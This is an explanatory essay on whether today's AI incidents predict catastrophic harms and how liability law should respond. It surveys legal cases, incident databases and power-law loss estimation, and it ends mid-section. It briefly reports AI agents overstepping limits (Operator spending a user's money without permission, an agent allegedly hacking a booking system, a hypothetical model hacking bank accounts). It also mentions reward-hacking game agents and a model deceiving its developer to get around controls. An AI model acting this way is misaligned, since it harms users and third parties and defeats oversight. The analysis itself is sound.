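# Whether current AI harms predict the scale of larger AI harms, and how liability should treat them

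## The question, and the legal ideas it depends on

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system caused harm. Most recorded incidents have hurt individuals, cost someone a modest sum or embarrassed a company. Some researchers expect AI to cause catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or at least about a billion dollars in damage (statutes set their own thresholds). They disagree with their critics, and with each other, about whether the small incidents are evidence for that. The question matters to courts and legislatures because they are now deciding when AI companies must pay for harm their systems cause.

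A few cases illustrate the ordinary failures and what they cost. In 2023 iTutorGroup, which sells English lessons to students in China, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a suit over its hiring software. The EEOC (2023), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, had accused the company of programming the software to reject more than 200 older applicants automatically. The settlement comes to roughly $1,800 an applicant, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, records it as compensation and back pay. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint did not mention AI and described only a fixed rule: reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. News reports nonetheless treated this as an AI case.

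*Mobley v. Workday*, which does concern algorithmic judgment, is still running. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, African American and has a disability, alleges that he was turned down for scores of jobs whose applications went through Workday's screening software. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 a federal judge let several of the claims go forward and dismissed another, about Asian American applicants. Workday's defence is largely that it supplies software and does not do the hiring, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. No court has yet decided who, if anyone, should pay.

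The abusive chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. An apology, reported in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), attributed the behaviour to an update that ran for 16 hours in code separate from the underlying language model. A planned deal with the US government then fell through, The Independent wrote, drawing on reporting by Wired. But within days xAI also announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, Fortune (2025) reported, so it is hard to estimate how much, if anything, the lost business cost the company overall.

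Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's successor companies in November 2026 over Grok's image generator, alleging a proliferation of child sexual abuse material and other nonconsensual intimate images. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, while the companies blame "bad actors" and say they tightened protections promptly (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The suits are undecided.

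The case against Air Canada was smaller and is finished. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but another page on the site ruled that out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, deciding the matter as a small claim, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

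Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte Australia sold the Australian government a report containing a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist, both apparently generated by AI. The firm refunded a little over A$97,000 of the contract, which was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Writers on liability distinguish the developer, the company that builds a model, from the deployer, the company or person that uses it. Air Canada and Deloitte paid as deployers. iTutorGroup paid because of software it used in its own recruiting, and xAI was both developer and deployer. The payments in these cases were all small for a large company.

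### Two questions

The empirical question is whether failures like these show how large the harms from later AI systems can be. "How large" could mean either the worst single event or the total of a great many events. The law and policy question is what liability law should do given the answer, or given that nobody has a firm one.

A view on whether current AI harms predict larger ones does not settle how liability should treat them. Someone who thinks that hiring bias reveals nothing about catastrophe may still want demanding rules for developers, because an uninformative record is no comfort. Someone who thinks each incident foreshadows something worse may conclude that lawsuits arrive too late and that safety regulation should be the main safeguard. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would probably also choose regulation over private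 suits if they had to pick one, but their reason is the limits of lawsuits, not any reading of the incidents. They still give lawsuits a supporting role, and a larger one while regulation is missing.

### Four positions on what the failures show

Some people see the present failures as early forms of larger ones. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) discusses offensive or confidently false chatbot output and game-playing programs that collect rewards in ways their designers did not want. Dung classes both as misalignment, meaning that a system's goals differ from its designers' goals. Dung argues that misalignment is hard to detect, predict and remedy, and that more capable systems will be both harder to align and more harmful when misaligned. *AI Accidents*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,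 similarly warns that accidents had already happened while most uses of AI were low-stakes, such as ranking newsfeeds, and that governments and businesses were preparing to put the same fragile methods into critical systems.

An AI agent takes actions, such as buying things, on a user's behalf. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) notes that the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger misspending. If so, the purchase was a warning shot, a limited harm that reveals the danger of a larger one before it happens.

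Others hold that the large harms will differ in kind from current ones, so the present record understates them. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) as "a single decisive event" rather than a sum of lesser ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as representative of this view. It also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from concerns about AI ethics. If the danger lies in systems far more capable than those that produced the present record, that record of wrongful rejections and bad refunds could look mild until the disaster happens.

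Hinton was setting apart the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on the social harms of AI. Gebru is a prominent proponent of the view that present harms are the real problem and that talk of catastrophe distracts from them. On this view, the antisemitic posts and the rejection of applicants are the problems to fix, whether or not they foreshadow larger harms.

Kasirzadeh's own view is that ordinary harms can become large by accumulating. In the simplest case, many small harms of the same kind (an accumulating harm) may add up to a large total. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis goes further. It holds that disruptions such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks interact and wear down institutions, markets and social trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh presents this as a way to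 reconcile the two camps because, if it is right, the harms that concern Gebru could lead to the outcome that concerns Ord.

The positions overlap more than their holders' disputes suggest, because one can expect future AI harms to have causes similar to those of current ones but different consequences. Dung, for example, argues from present cases but also thinks that misaligned advanced systems would pose a new kind of threat, because accidents usually stay limited in time and place, whereas a system with harmful goals might keep working against people.

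### Tort liability and its two main standards

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, and it is enforced through civil lawsuits. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges have developed most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it, and each American state has its own version. It covers new technologies by default. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and owes this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A harm is legally foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm.

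Much of what people call AI liability falls outside tort law. Air Canada's payment is the only one described above that came from a tort judgment. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup over employment discrimination, Deloitte returned part of its fee, and the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection statutes.

Negligence is liability that depends on showing a failure to take reasonable care. In *Moffatt*, which concerned a form of negligence called negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this led to a loss. The tribunal found Air Canada careless because it had not taken reasonable steps to keep its chatbot accurate and could not explain why a customer should check one part of its website against another.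 In larger cases, courts also consider precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs.

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But outside narrow circumstances, negligence law imposes no duty of care to avoid causing purely economic or emotional injury, a gap that directly affects present harms. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent built on an AI model defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless, and neither the developer nor anyone else is liable under existing negligence doctrine. Moffatt's loss was also purely economic, but the tribunal found a duty in the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. Many of the small harms in the AI record would not involve a relationship that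 supports such a duty.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They look at how great the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. (Products liability, a separate set of rules for defective goods, mixes strict and fault-based standards, and American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.)

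A hypothetical case shows how negligence and strict liability differ in practice. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a user who tells a model to make money, which the model does by hacking into bank accounts. Under negligence, the account owners would have to show that the developer failed to take some reasonable precaution in testing, release or monitoring. Under strict liability they would not have to show this, but they would still have to trace the loss to the developer's system. In 2026 Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described a similar but trivial case from Australia, where a user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

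Commentators disagree about whether courts should make the change. An essay in the magazine Noema proposes that the law treat frontier AI development, the building of the most capable systems, like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, arguing that AI models widely benefit people who never pay the developer, so a developer who must pay for every harm may hold back useful systems. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

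A claimant who wins usually receives compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the loss. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal calculated the fare difference to the cent because it aimed to put the traveller where they would have been without the false statement. Punitive damages are money beyond the claimant's loss, awarded to punish or deter. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* lists injunctions as a third remedy. iTutorGroup's settlement included one, which bars the company from asking applicants for their date of birth before offering them a job. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, and he proposes loosening both constraints. He adds that these proposals are much more controversial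 than the account of existing law behind them.

### Liability as a price on expected harm

Compensation looks backward, but much of the interest in AI liability comes from its effect on what companies do beforehand. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. The quantity that matters is the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the loss

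Kasirzadeh illustrates the formula with a chatbot that gives medical advice. If the chance of wrong advice is 1% and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This assumes that every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If a doctor's check costs $1,000 per consultation and halves the chance of error, it prevents $2,500 of expected harm, so a firm that bears the whole loss will pay for it.

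Under negligence, a firm that has bought the check has arguably taken reasonable care and so owes nothing for the errors that slip through, leaving patients to bear the remaining $2,500 in losses. Under strict liability, the firm pays for those losses too. This gives it a reason to look for further precautions that no court would have thought to require, and perhaps to offer fewer consultations.

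Liability deters less when the firm doesn't pay for the whole loss. If only one injured patient in ten brings a successful claim, the firm's expected cost without the check falls to $500. The check now saves it only $250, so the firm is better off leaving it out, although the patients' uncompensated losses are then $2,250 higher per consultation. One argument for punitive damages is that they can correct this. If each successful claimant received ten times the loss, the firm would again face an expected cost of $5,000. Missing claims are a realistic worry for AI. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, a person whose bank password a criminal has stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. When harm is spread thinly over many victims, none of them has much reason to sue. A firm may also be unable to pay for a very large loss.

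Even a firm that expects to pay in full acts on its own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that, perversely, the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally", rather than those whose models are safest. Experience will correct a bad estimate of common errors fairly soon, but a bad estimate of rare ones can go uncorrected for much longer. If each consultation in the medical example also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that costs a billion dollars, the expected harm would rise by $1,000 per consultation, a fifth of the original figure. After 100,000 consultations without the doctor's check, the firm would have seen about a thousand ordinary errors, but there would be a 90% chance that it had never seen the billion-dollar failure.

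## What the record of AI incidents shows

Several groups pool reports of AI failures from many firms and countries, because a single firm may never see a rare failure. The largest collection holds more than thirty times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, mainly because the groups use different sources and define incidents differently.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, most of them press reports, and human editors review them. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The database therefore includes harms that are only alleged, as well as near misses, which caused little or no harm but could easily have caused much more. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton,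 2026) reports that editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents and hazards in the news. Under the OECD's definitions, an incident must have led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard might have led to such harm. The OECD gives one total for both, which was about 18,935 in November 2026.

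AIAAIC, a repository of "incidents and controversies", has editors and accepts public submissions. Its definition requires a sudden event that becomes public, so a failure a company keeps secret does not qualify.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each one by domain, cause and severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker had covered 1,600 incidents at the latest count, and its makers had spot-checked the labels but not yet validated them systematically.

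*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest collection, started from 683 million records, nearly all of them news articles, and used software to pick out 264,776 reports of concrete AI failures or harms. Grouping reports of the same event reduced these to 54,386 incidents, but that number depends heavily on the grouping rule. A loose rule, which added a report to a group if it matched any one member, combined more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. The rule they adopted requires a match with every member, and it tends to split single events into several. On a test set of 351 known incidents, it produced 476. If it splits events that often throughout the collection, the true figure is closer to 40,000.

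### What kinds of failure the record contains

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT data as of 10 June 2026. Each incident has one domain label.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
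| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Discrimination is a poor summary of this record. Its domain accounts for about one incident in six and also includes toxic content, so a chatbot that praises Hitler could be counted with a biased hiring tool. Because each incident gets only one label, the count may miss some discrimination in other domains. Reporting probably misses more, since a rejected job applicant seldom learns the reason, whereas a fake video of a politician is public from the start.

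The most common type of reported AI incident is now a person using AI to hurt someone else. Most of the malicious incidents in the last three years have been frauds, scams or targeted attacks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The share of incidents that people caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. About half of the reports now involve tools that generate video, voices or images.

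Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found much the same when they coded 499 incidents by hand. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, more than any other cause. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, which matters for liability because such victims usually have no contract with anyone involved.

RiskNet has a different breakdown. Its largest category is lack of capability or robustness, at 20%, followed by "cyberattacks, weapon development or use & mass harm" at 18% and fraud at 12%. The MIT data contain few cyberattacks. The sources may partly explain the difference, since one licensed archive of negative Chinese news about AI supplied about two thirds of RiskNet's event reports. The labels are also not very reliable. The model that labelled the full dataset scored 0.58 out of 1 when tested on these finer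 categories, on a standard measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels.

### How severe the incidents are

The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate every incident for several kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. In the June 2026 data, each incident had thirty ratings, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten kinds. The scale ran from 0 to 5, where 1 meant negligible and 5 meant catastrophic. A 2018 incident that hurt aeroplane passengers and crew got a 4 for direct physical harm, and another that year that hurt warehouse workers got a 2.

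For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are rated 1, or "negligible", and ten are rated 5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a sexual deepfake that cost its victim no money counts as a negligible financial harm. The 78% therefore combines small losses with incidents that had nothing to do with money. The ten incidents rated 5 are more informative because, if the model rated them correctly, the record already contains some very large losses.

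Giudici and colleagues combine the ratings for each kind of harm into a single score, which is higher when incidents rate higher on the scale. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest (0.36), and infrastructure and environmental harm score lowest (both about 0.25). Their main index, which combines the three routes to harm, almost reverses this order, with environmental and infrastructure harm at the top.

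The reversal occurs because the main index measures how unevenly incidents fall across the five positive levels, and a category where nearly every incident is negligible is about as uneven as possible. Environmental harm scores 0.461, and the formula would give 0.462 if all 1,498 incidents were rated 1 by all three routes. Giudici and colleagues caution that high values need not mean greater severity. They also suggest that the top categories may warrant closer examination, but the index alone gives little reason to think so.

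A more basic limit is that the ratings are ranks, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unknown factor. Nobody can add them up or use them to estimate how much larger a future loss could be. Such an estimate requires measuring losses in money or lives, particularly if AI losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events make up much or most of the total.

### An early forecast

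Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, was extrapolating from AI failures before any of these collections existed. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 failures, from a 1959 "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real-world problems to a fatal self-driving car crash and an abusive Twitter chatbot in 2016. The list includes only the first case of each kind of failure and leaves out hacking and other deliberate causes. Even so, the paper reports "an exponential trend".

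Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 or 2016, but anyone compiling such a list in 2016 would have found recent failures more easily than old ones, and 16 hand-picked cases are very few for fitting a curve. The entries also don't become more serious over time. They include a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and a "trillion dollar" stock market crash in 2010, while one of the 2016 entries is a Go-playing program losing a game.

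Yampolskiy drew a general rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." The predictions that followed included AI doctors that misdiagnose patients in ways a human doctor would not, and employee screening software that is systematically biased. Yampolskiy forecast more broadly that failures would become more frequent and severe in proportion to the systems' capability. Yampolskiy (2018) repeated this forecast in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*.

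Both papers also claim that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, "may cause a catastrophic event without a chance for recovery". They argue that a general AI would have all the failure modes of narrower systems plus new ones, and could make mistakes that affect everything. Cybersecurity defenders can sometimes lose and recover, but Yampolskiy thinks AI safety must stop every failure, and that no security system has ever done so. The claim about superintelligence does not follow from the list, and incidents with less capable systems cannot confirm or refute it.

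Incident records can be used to test the forecast that AI incidents will become more frequent, and the number of reported incidents has risen as forecast. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Globaia cites. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) found that the OECD monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. Growth since then looks less steady. The monitor's total stood at about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 and rose by some 1,300 over the next eight weeks. If most of those were new events, that is around 700 a month. The paper's projections for 2030 range from more than 2,500 a month to fewer than when it was written, so the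 trend so far is a weak guide to future numbers.

The forecast was also easy to get right. AI use was growing so fast that almost any prediction of more failures would have come true, whether or not greater capability caused them.

There is less evidence on seriousness. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of incidents with moderate or high ratings for several kinds of harm has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the total number of reported incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Serious incidents therefore seem to have increased faster than the rest between 2023 and 2024. This is some support for Yampolskiy, though it depends on a language model's ratings of press reports.

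### Fewer incidents per use, larger worst cases

Road-safety statistics divide deaths by miles driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought a similar measure for the most advanced AI systems. The resulting calculation suggests that incidents per unit of use are falling, while the report argues separately that the largest losses are rising. The calculation comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

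The company found no dataset with both incidents and use, so it built two indices, setting each series in them to 1 in 2023 where data allowed. The incident index averages four series:

- generative and frontier AI entries in the AI Incident Database;
- OpenAI's disclosures, such as content moderation actions and reports of child exploitation material;
- similar disclosures from Anthropic, including banned accounts;
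- lawsuits that involve generative or frontier AI.

The usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models processed, and businesses' spending on access to models, which counts twice. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore 0.196, about 80% lower than two years earlier.

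The company then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and it still fell by between 69% and 89%. When the company left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so only company disclosures remained, and much of their 2023 data is missing. The result therefore does not depend on any single series. The tests are weaker evidence against a bias that several series share. For example, journalists may lose interest in routine failures, or usage figures may grow faster than real use because models that "reason" at length before answering process far more text per question.

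One comparison in the appendix avoids part of this problem because its incident and usage figures both come from OpenAI, which makes them the most closely matched pair. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. At the pace of the combined indices, they would have fallen by more than half. Trout and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide a real improvement.

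The total number of AI incidents can grow even as each use becomes safer. Suppose people use AI systems a billion times in one year and the databases record 200 incidents. The next year there are 4 billion uses and 400 recorded incidents. Society then has twice as many recorded incidents to deal with, even though the rate per use has halved, from 0.2 to 0.1 per million.

Now suppose that one incident in five reached the databases in the first year, but only one in ten in the second. The true number of incidents then rose from 1,000 to 4,000, but the true rate was one per million in both years, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the change in reporting. For reporting alone to produce an 80% decline, the reported share would have to fall to about a fifth of its earlier level. That is a large drop for two years, so some of the improvement that the company found is probably real.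 Trout and colleagues say that three annual data points are too few for strong conclusions, and that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

Trout and colleagues argue from examples that the largest losses are rising. They start with the Air Canada chatbot's error in 2022, which cost about C$800. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits over chatbots, and Trout and colleagues think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

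This is plausible for chatbots and the agents built on similar models, which people now trust with more important tasks. It is not a trend for AI as a whole, because Yampolskiy's list already included a robot killing a man in 2015. The later examples are mostly unproven claims. The largest loss on record also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if no individual use has become more dangerous.

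### What the collections miss

Much of what enters these collections depends on press coverage. Li and colleagues expect the collections to overrepresent sensational and easily understood failures, such as deepfake impersonations, and to underrepresent failures inside companies or in employees' unapproved use of AI. Firms have little reason to publicise their own mistakes. An MIT slide presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, states that "most incidents of harm from AI are not reported". Growing interest in AI can also increase the number of recorded incidents, because more journalists look for its failures. The OECD observes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news even as they seem to get more coverage.

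Definitions of an incident differ, and so do ways of counting them. iTutorGroup's software allegedly rejected more than 200 applicants, which could count as one incident or more than 200. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem when repeated failures of one model should count as a single incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues concluded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable. Totals drawn from the same database also vary. The AI Index gives 362 incidents for 2025, while the news site Cybernews counted 346, according to TechRound. Editors add old events as they come to light, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that figures for past years may change.

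Harms without a single triggering event, such as the gradual loss of jobs, hardly appear at all.

Near misses may be the most serious omission from the record for anyone asking how large AI harms could become, because a near miss can reveal the size of a loss that only luck prevented. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but they seldom make the news. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries do so routinely. The law only partly fills this gap, since the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which must have caused actual harm. California's SB 53 also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

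## Estimating large losses from small ones

Insurers and earthquake researchers usually have many records of small events and few or none of the largest, so they fit a curve to the sizes they have observed and extend it to larger ones. Anyone who infers the scale of future AI harms from today's failures is in effect doing the same, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

### The power law

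The usual curve for heavy-tailed losses is a power law:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

Here X is the size of a loss, x_min is the smallest loss to which the curve applies, and P(X > x) is the share of those losses that exceed x. The exponent a sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above ten times a given size are a tenth as common as losses above that size if a is 1, and a hundredth as common if a is 2. Many papers instead report α, which is a + 1.

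Suppose a record contains 1,000 AI losses above x_min = $1 million. A billion dollars is 1,000 times x_min, so the expected number of losses above $1 billion is 1,000 × 1,000^(−a).

| a | Expected number above $1 billion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | $3 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | $2 million |

So the same 1,000 losses could go with eight billion-dollar disasters or with practically none.

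Sorting the losses into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on) shows where the infinite averages come from. When a is 1, each band has a tenth as many losses as the band below it, but they are ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the total. The bands never end, so the total has no limit. When a is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below. When a is 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much as the one below, and the average is finite.

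Real losses are limited, if only by the world's wealth. But when a is below 1, the average loss depends mostly on that limit. With a = 0.7, the average is about $24 million if losses are capped at $1 billion, and about $208 million if they are capped at $1 trillion. A firm or insurer calculating expected harm would therefore need to know the worst possible loss, which a record of small losses doesn't contain.

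### How much data it takes

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard way to estimate the exponent a from n losses. In the notation used here, the estimate is n divided by the sum of ln(x / x_min) over all the losses, and its standard error is roughly a/√n.

With 20 losses and an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.22, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from about 0.55 to 1.45. For the record of 1,000 losses described above, the predicted number of billion-dollar events could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 22. Fitting to 1,000 losses instead of 20 would narrow that to between about 0.6 and 1.5 events, which would be useful.

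Using a power law to estimate large losses from small ones is useful only if the losses follow one. Clauset and colleagues warn that a straight line on a logarithmic plot is poor evidence of a power law. They recommend testing whether the data are consistent with a power law, then comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal, in which the probability of very large values falls faster. Even then, they think researchers can rarely be certain that the data follow a power law.

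AI loss data are not nearly good enough for this method. Even if someone put a reliable dollar figure on each of the ten incidents that MIT's tracker rates highest for direct financial harm, an exponent estimated from those ten losses would have a standard error of about a third of its value. Cyber losses and terrorist attacks have much longer records, so they better show what the method can do.

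### Cyber losses and terrorist attacks

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. They measured each event by how many people's records were lost. Above about 70,000 records, the tail exponent of the size distribution was 0.7 ± 0.1. The frequency of events rose steeply until mid-2006 and then levelled off, but the mix of large and small events hardly changed.

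With an exponent that low, doubling the length of the period studied multiplies the total number of stolen records by about 2.7, even if thefts occur at a constant rate, because a longer period has more chances to include an enormous theft. People could easily mistake this increase for a worsening trend.

Studies of financial losses from cyber incidents disagree about whether the average loss is finite. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with more than 132,000 cyber events from a commercial database but could use only 3,792, because the others lacked a loss figure or details of the company. The exponents they estimated were below 1, which implies an infinite average. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and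 found a finite average, which they call a necessary condition for insurability. Both findings could be right, because people who complain to the police may suffer quite different losses from companies in a commercial database.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to predict cyber catastrophes from smaller events. Using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, they identified more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They ranked the events by number of victims, because the claims did not show full economic losses, and fitted a curve with an exponent of about 0.74. Extending the curve, they expect an event the size of the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, about every 4 years. They expect one 100 times as large about every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

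They value a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion for this purpose, and conclude that insurers could bear a $200 billion loss every two centuries. But dividing each loss by its return period shows that the expected annual cost rises with the size of the event. It is about $0.5 billion for the MOVEit-sized event, $1 billion for one 100 times as large, and $2.2 billion for one 1,000 times as large. On this curve, much of the expected cost comes from events larger than any seen so far.

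At first sight, the forecast also fits the historical record poorly. The curve predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years, but the record shows nine if MOVEit cost $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses came between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 qualifies if the benchmark is slightly higher. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the frequency of large events changed a great deal within three decades.

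Terrorism is a more encouraging case. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were out of line with the rest of the record. They removed the New York attack from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and fitted curves to the others. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the exponent was about 1.4. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people, compared with 2,749 in New York.

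The power law gave a 30% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large over the 40 years. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave 19% and 11%. An analyst could therefore have used smaller attacks to see that one on this scale was a serious possibility, but could have estimated its probability only to within a factor of three. The result was similar when Clauset and Woodard used only data from before 2001. Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged much more widely, from 4% to 94%. Much of that spread came from their assumptions about the number of attacks, which ranged from 400 to 10,000 a year.

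### When it is safe to extend the curve

These extrapolations assume that the same process produces small and large events, that it stays stable over time, and that the events are independent. Clauset and Woodard accept that it would be foolish to expect social phenomena to meet these assumptions strictly, but argue that terrorism worldwide over several decades meets them well enough. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that statisticians who discussed their paper questioned whether it does.

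AI incidents probably meet these conditions less well than terrorist attacks do. The databases combine voice-cloning scams, biased hiring software and car crashes, which have little in common. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 losses above $1 million come from ordinary errors with an exponent of 2, and ten come from another process, perhaps automated cyberattacks, with an exponent of 0.7. The ordinary errors would then contribute 0.001 expected billion-dollar losses and the other ten would contribute 0.08, or about 99% of the total. A single curve fitted to all 1,000 losses could easily miss the risk from those ten.

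Stability is also doubtful, because the systems and their uses change every few months. Losses are not independent when many victims rely on the same model. If a faulty update to a shared model costs a thousand firms $1 million each on the same day, the record gains one billion-dollar event, rather than the thousand small events it would gain if the firms had lost the money on different days for unrelated reasons. This is called a correlated failure, and earlier losses at separate firms would give little idea of its size.

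### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Drug trials often find no cases of the side effect researchers feared. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that this doesn't establish that the drug is safe. If none of n patients had the side effect, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. If the true probability were 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients would be (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%.

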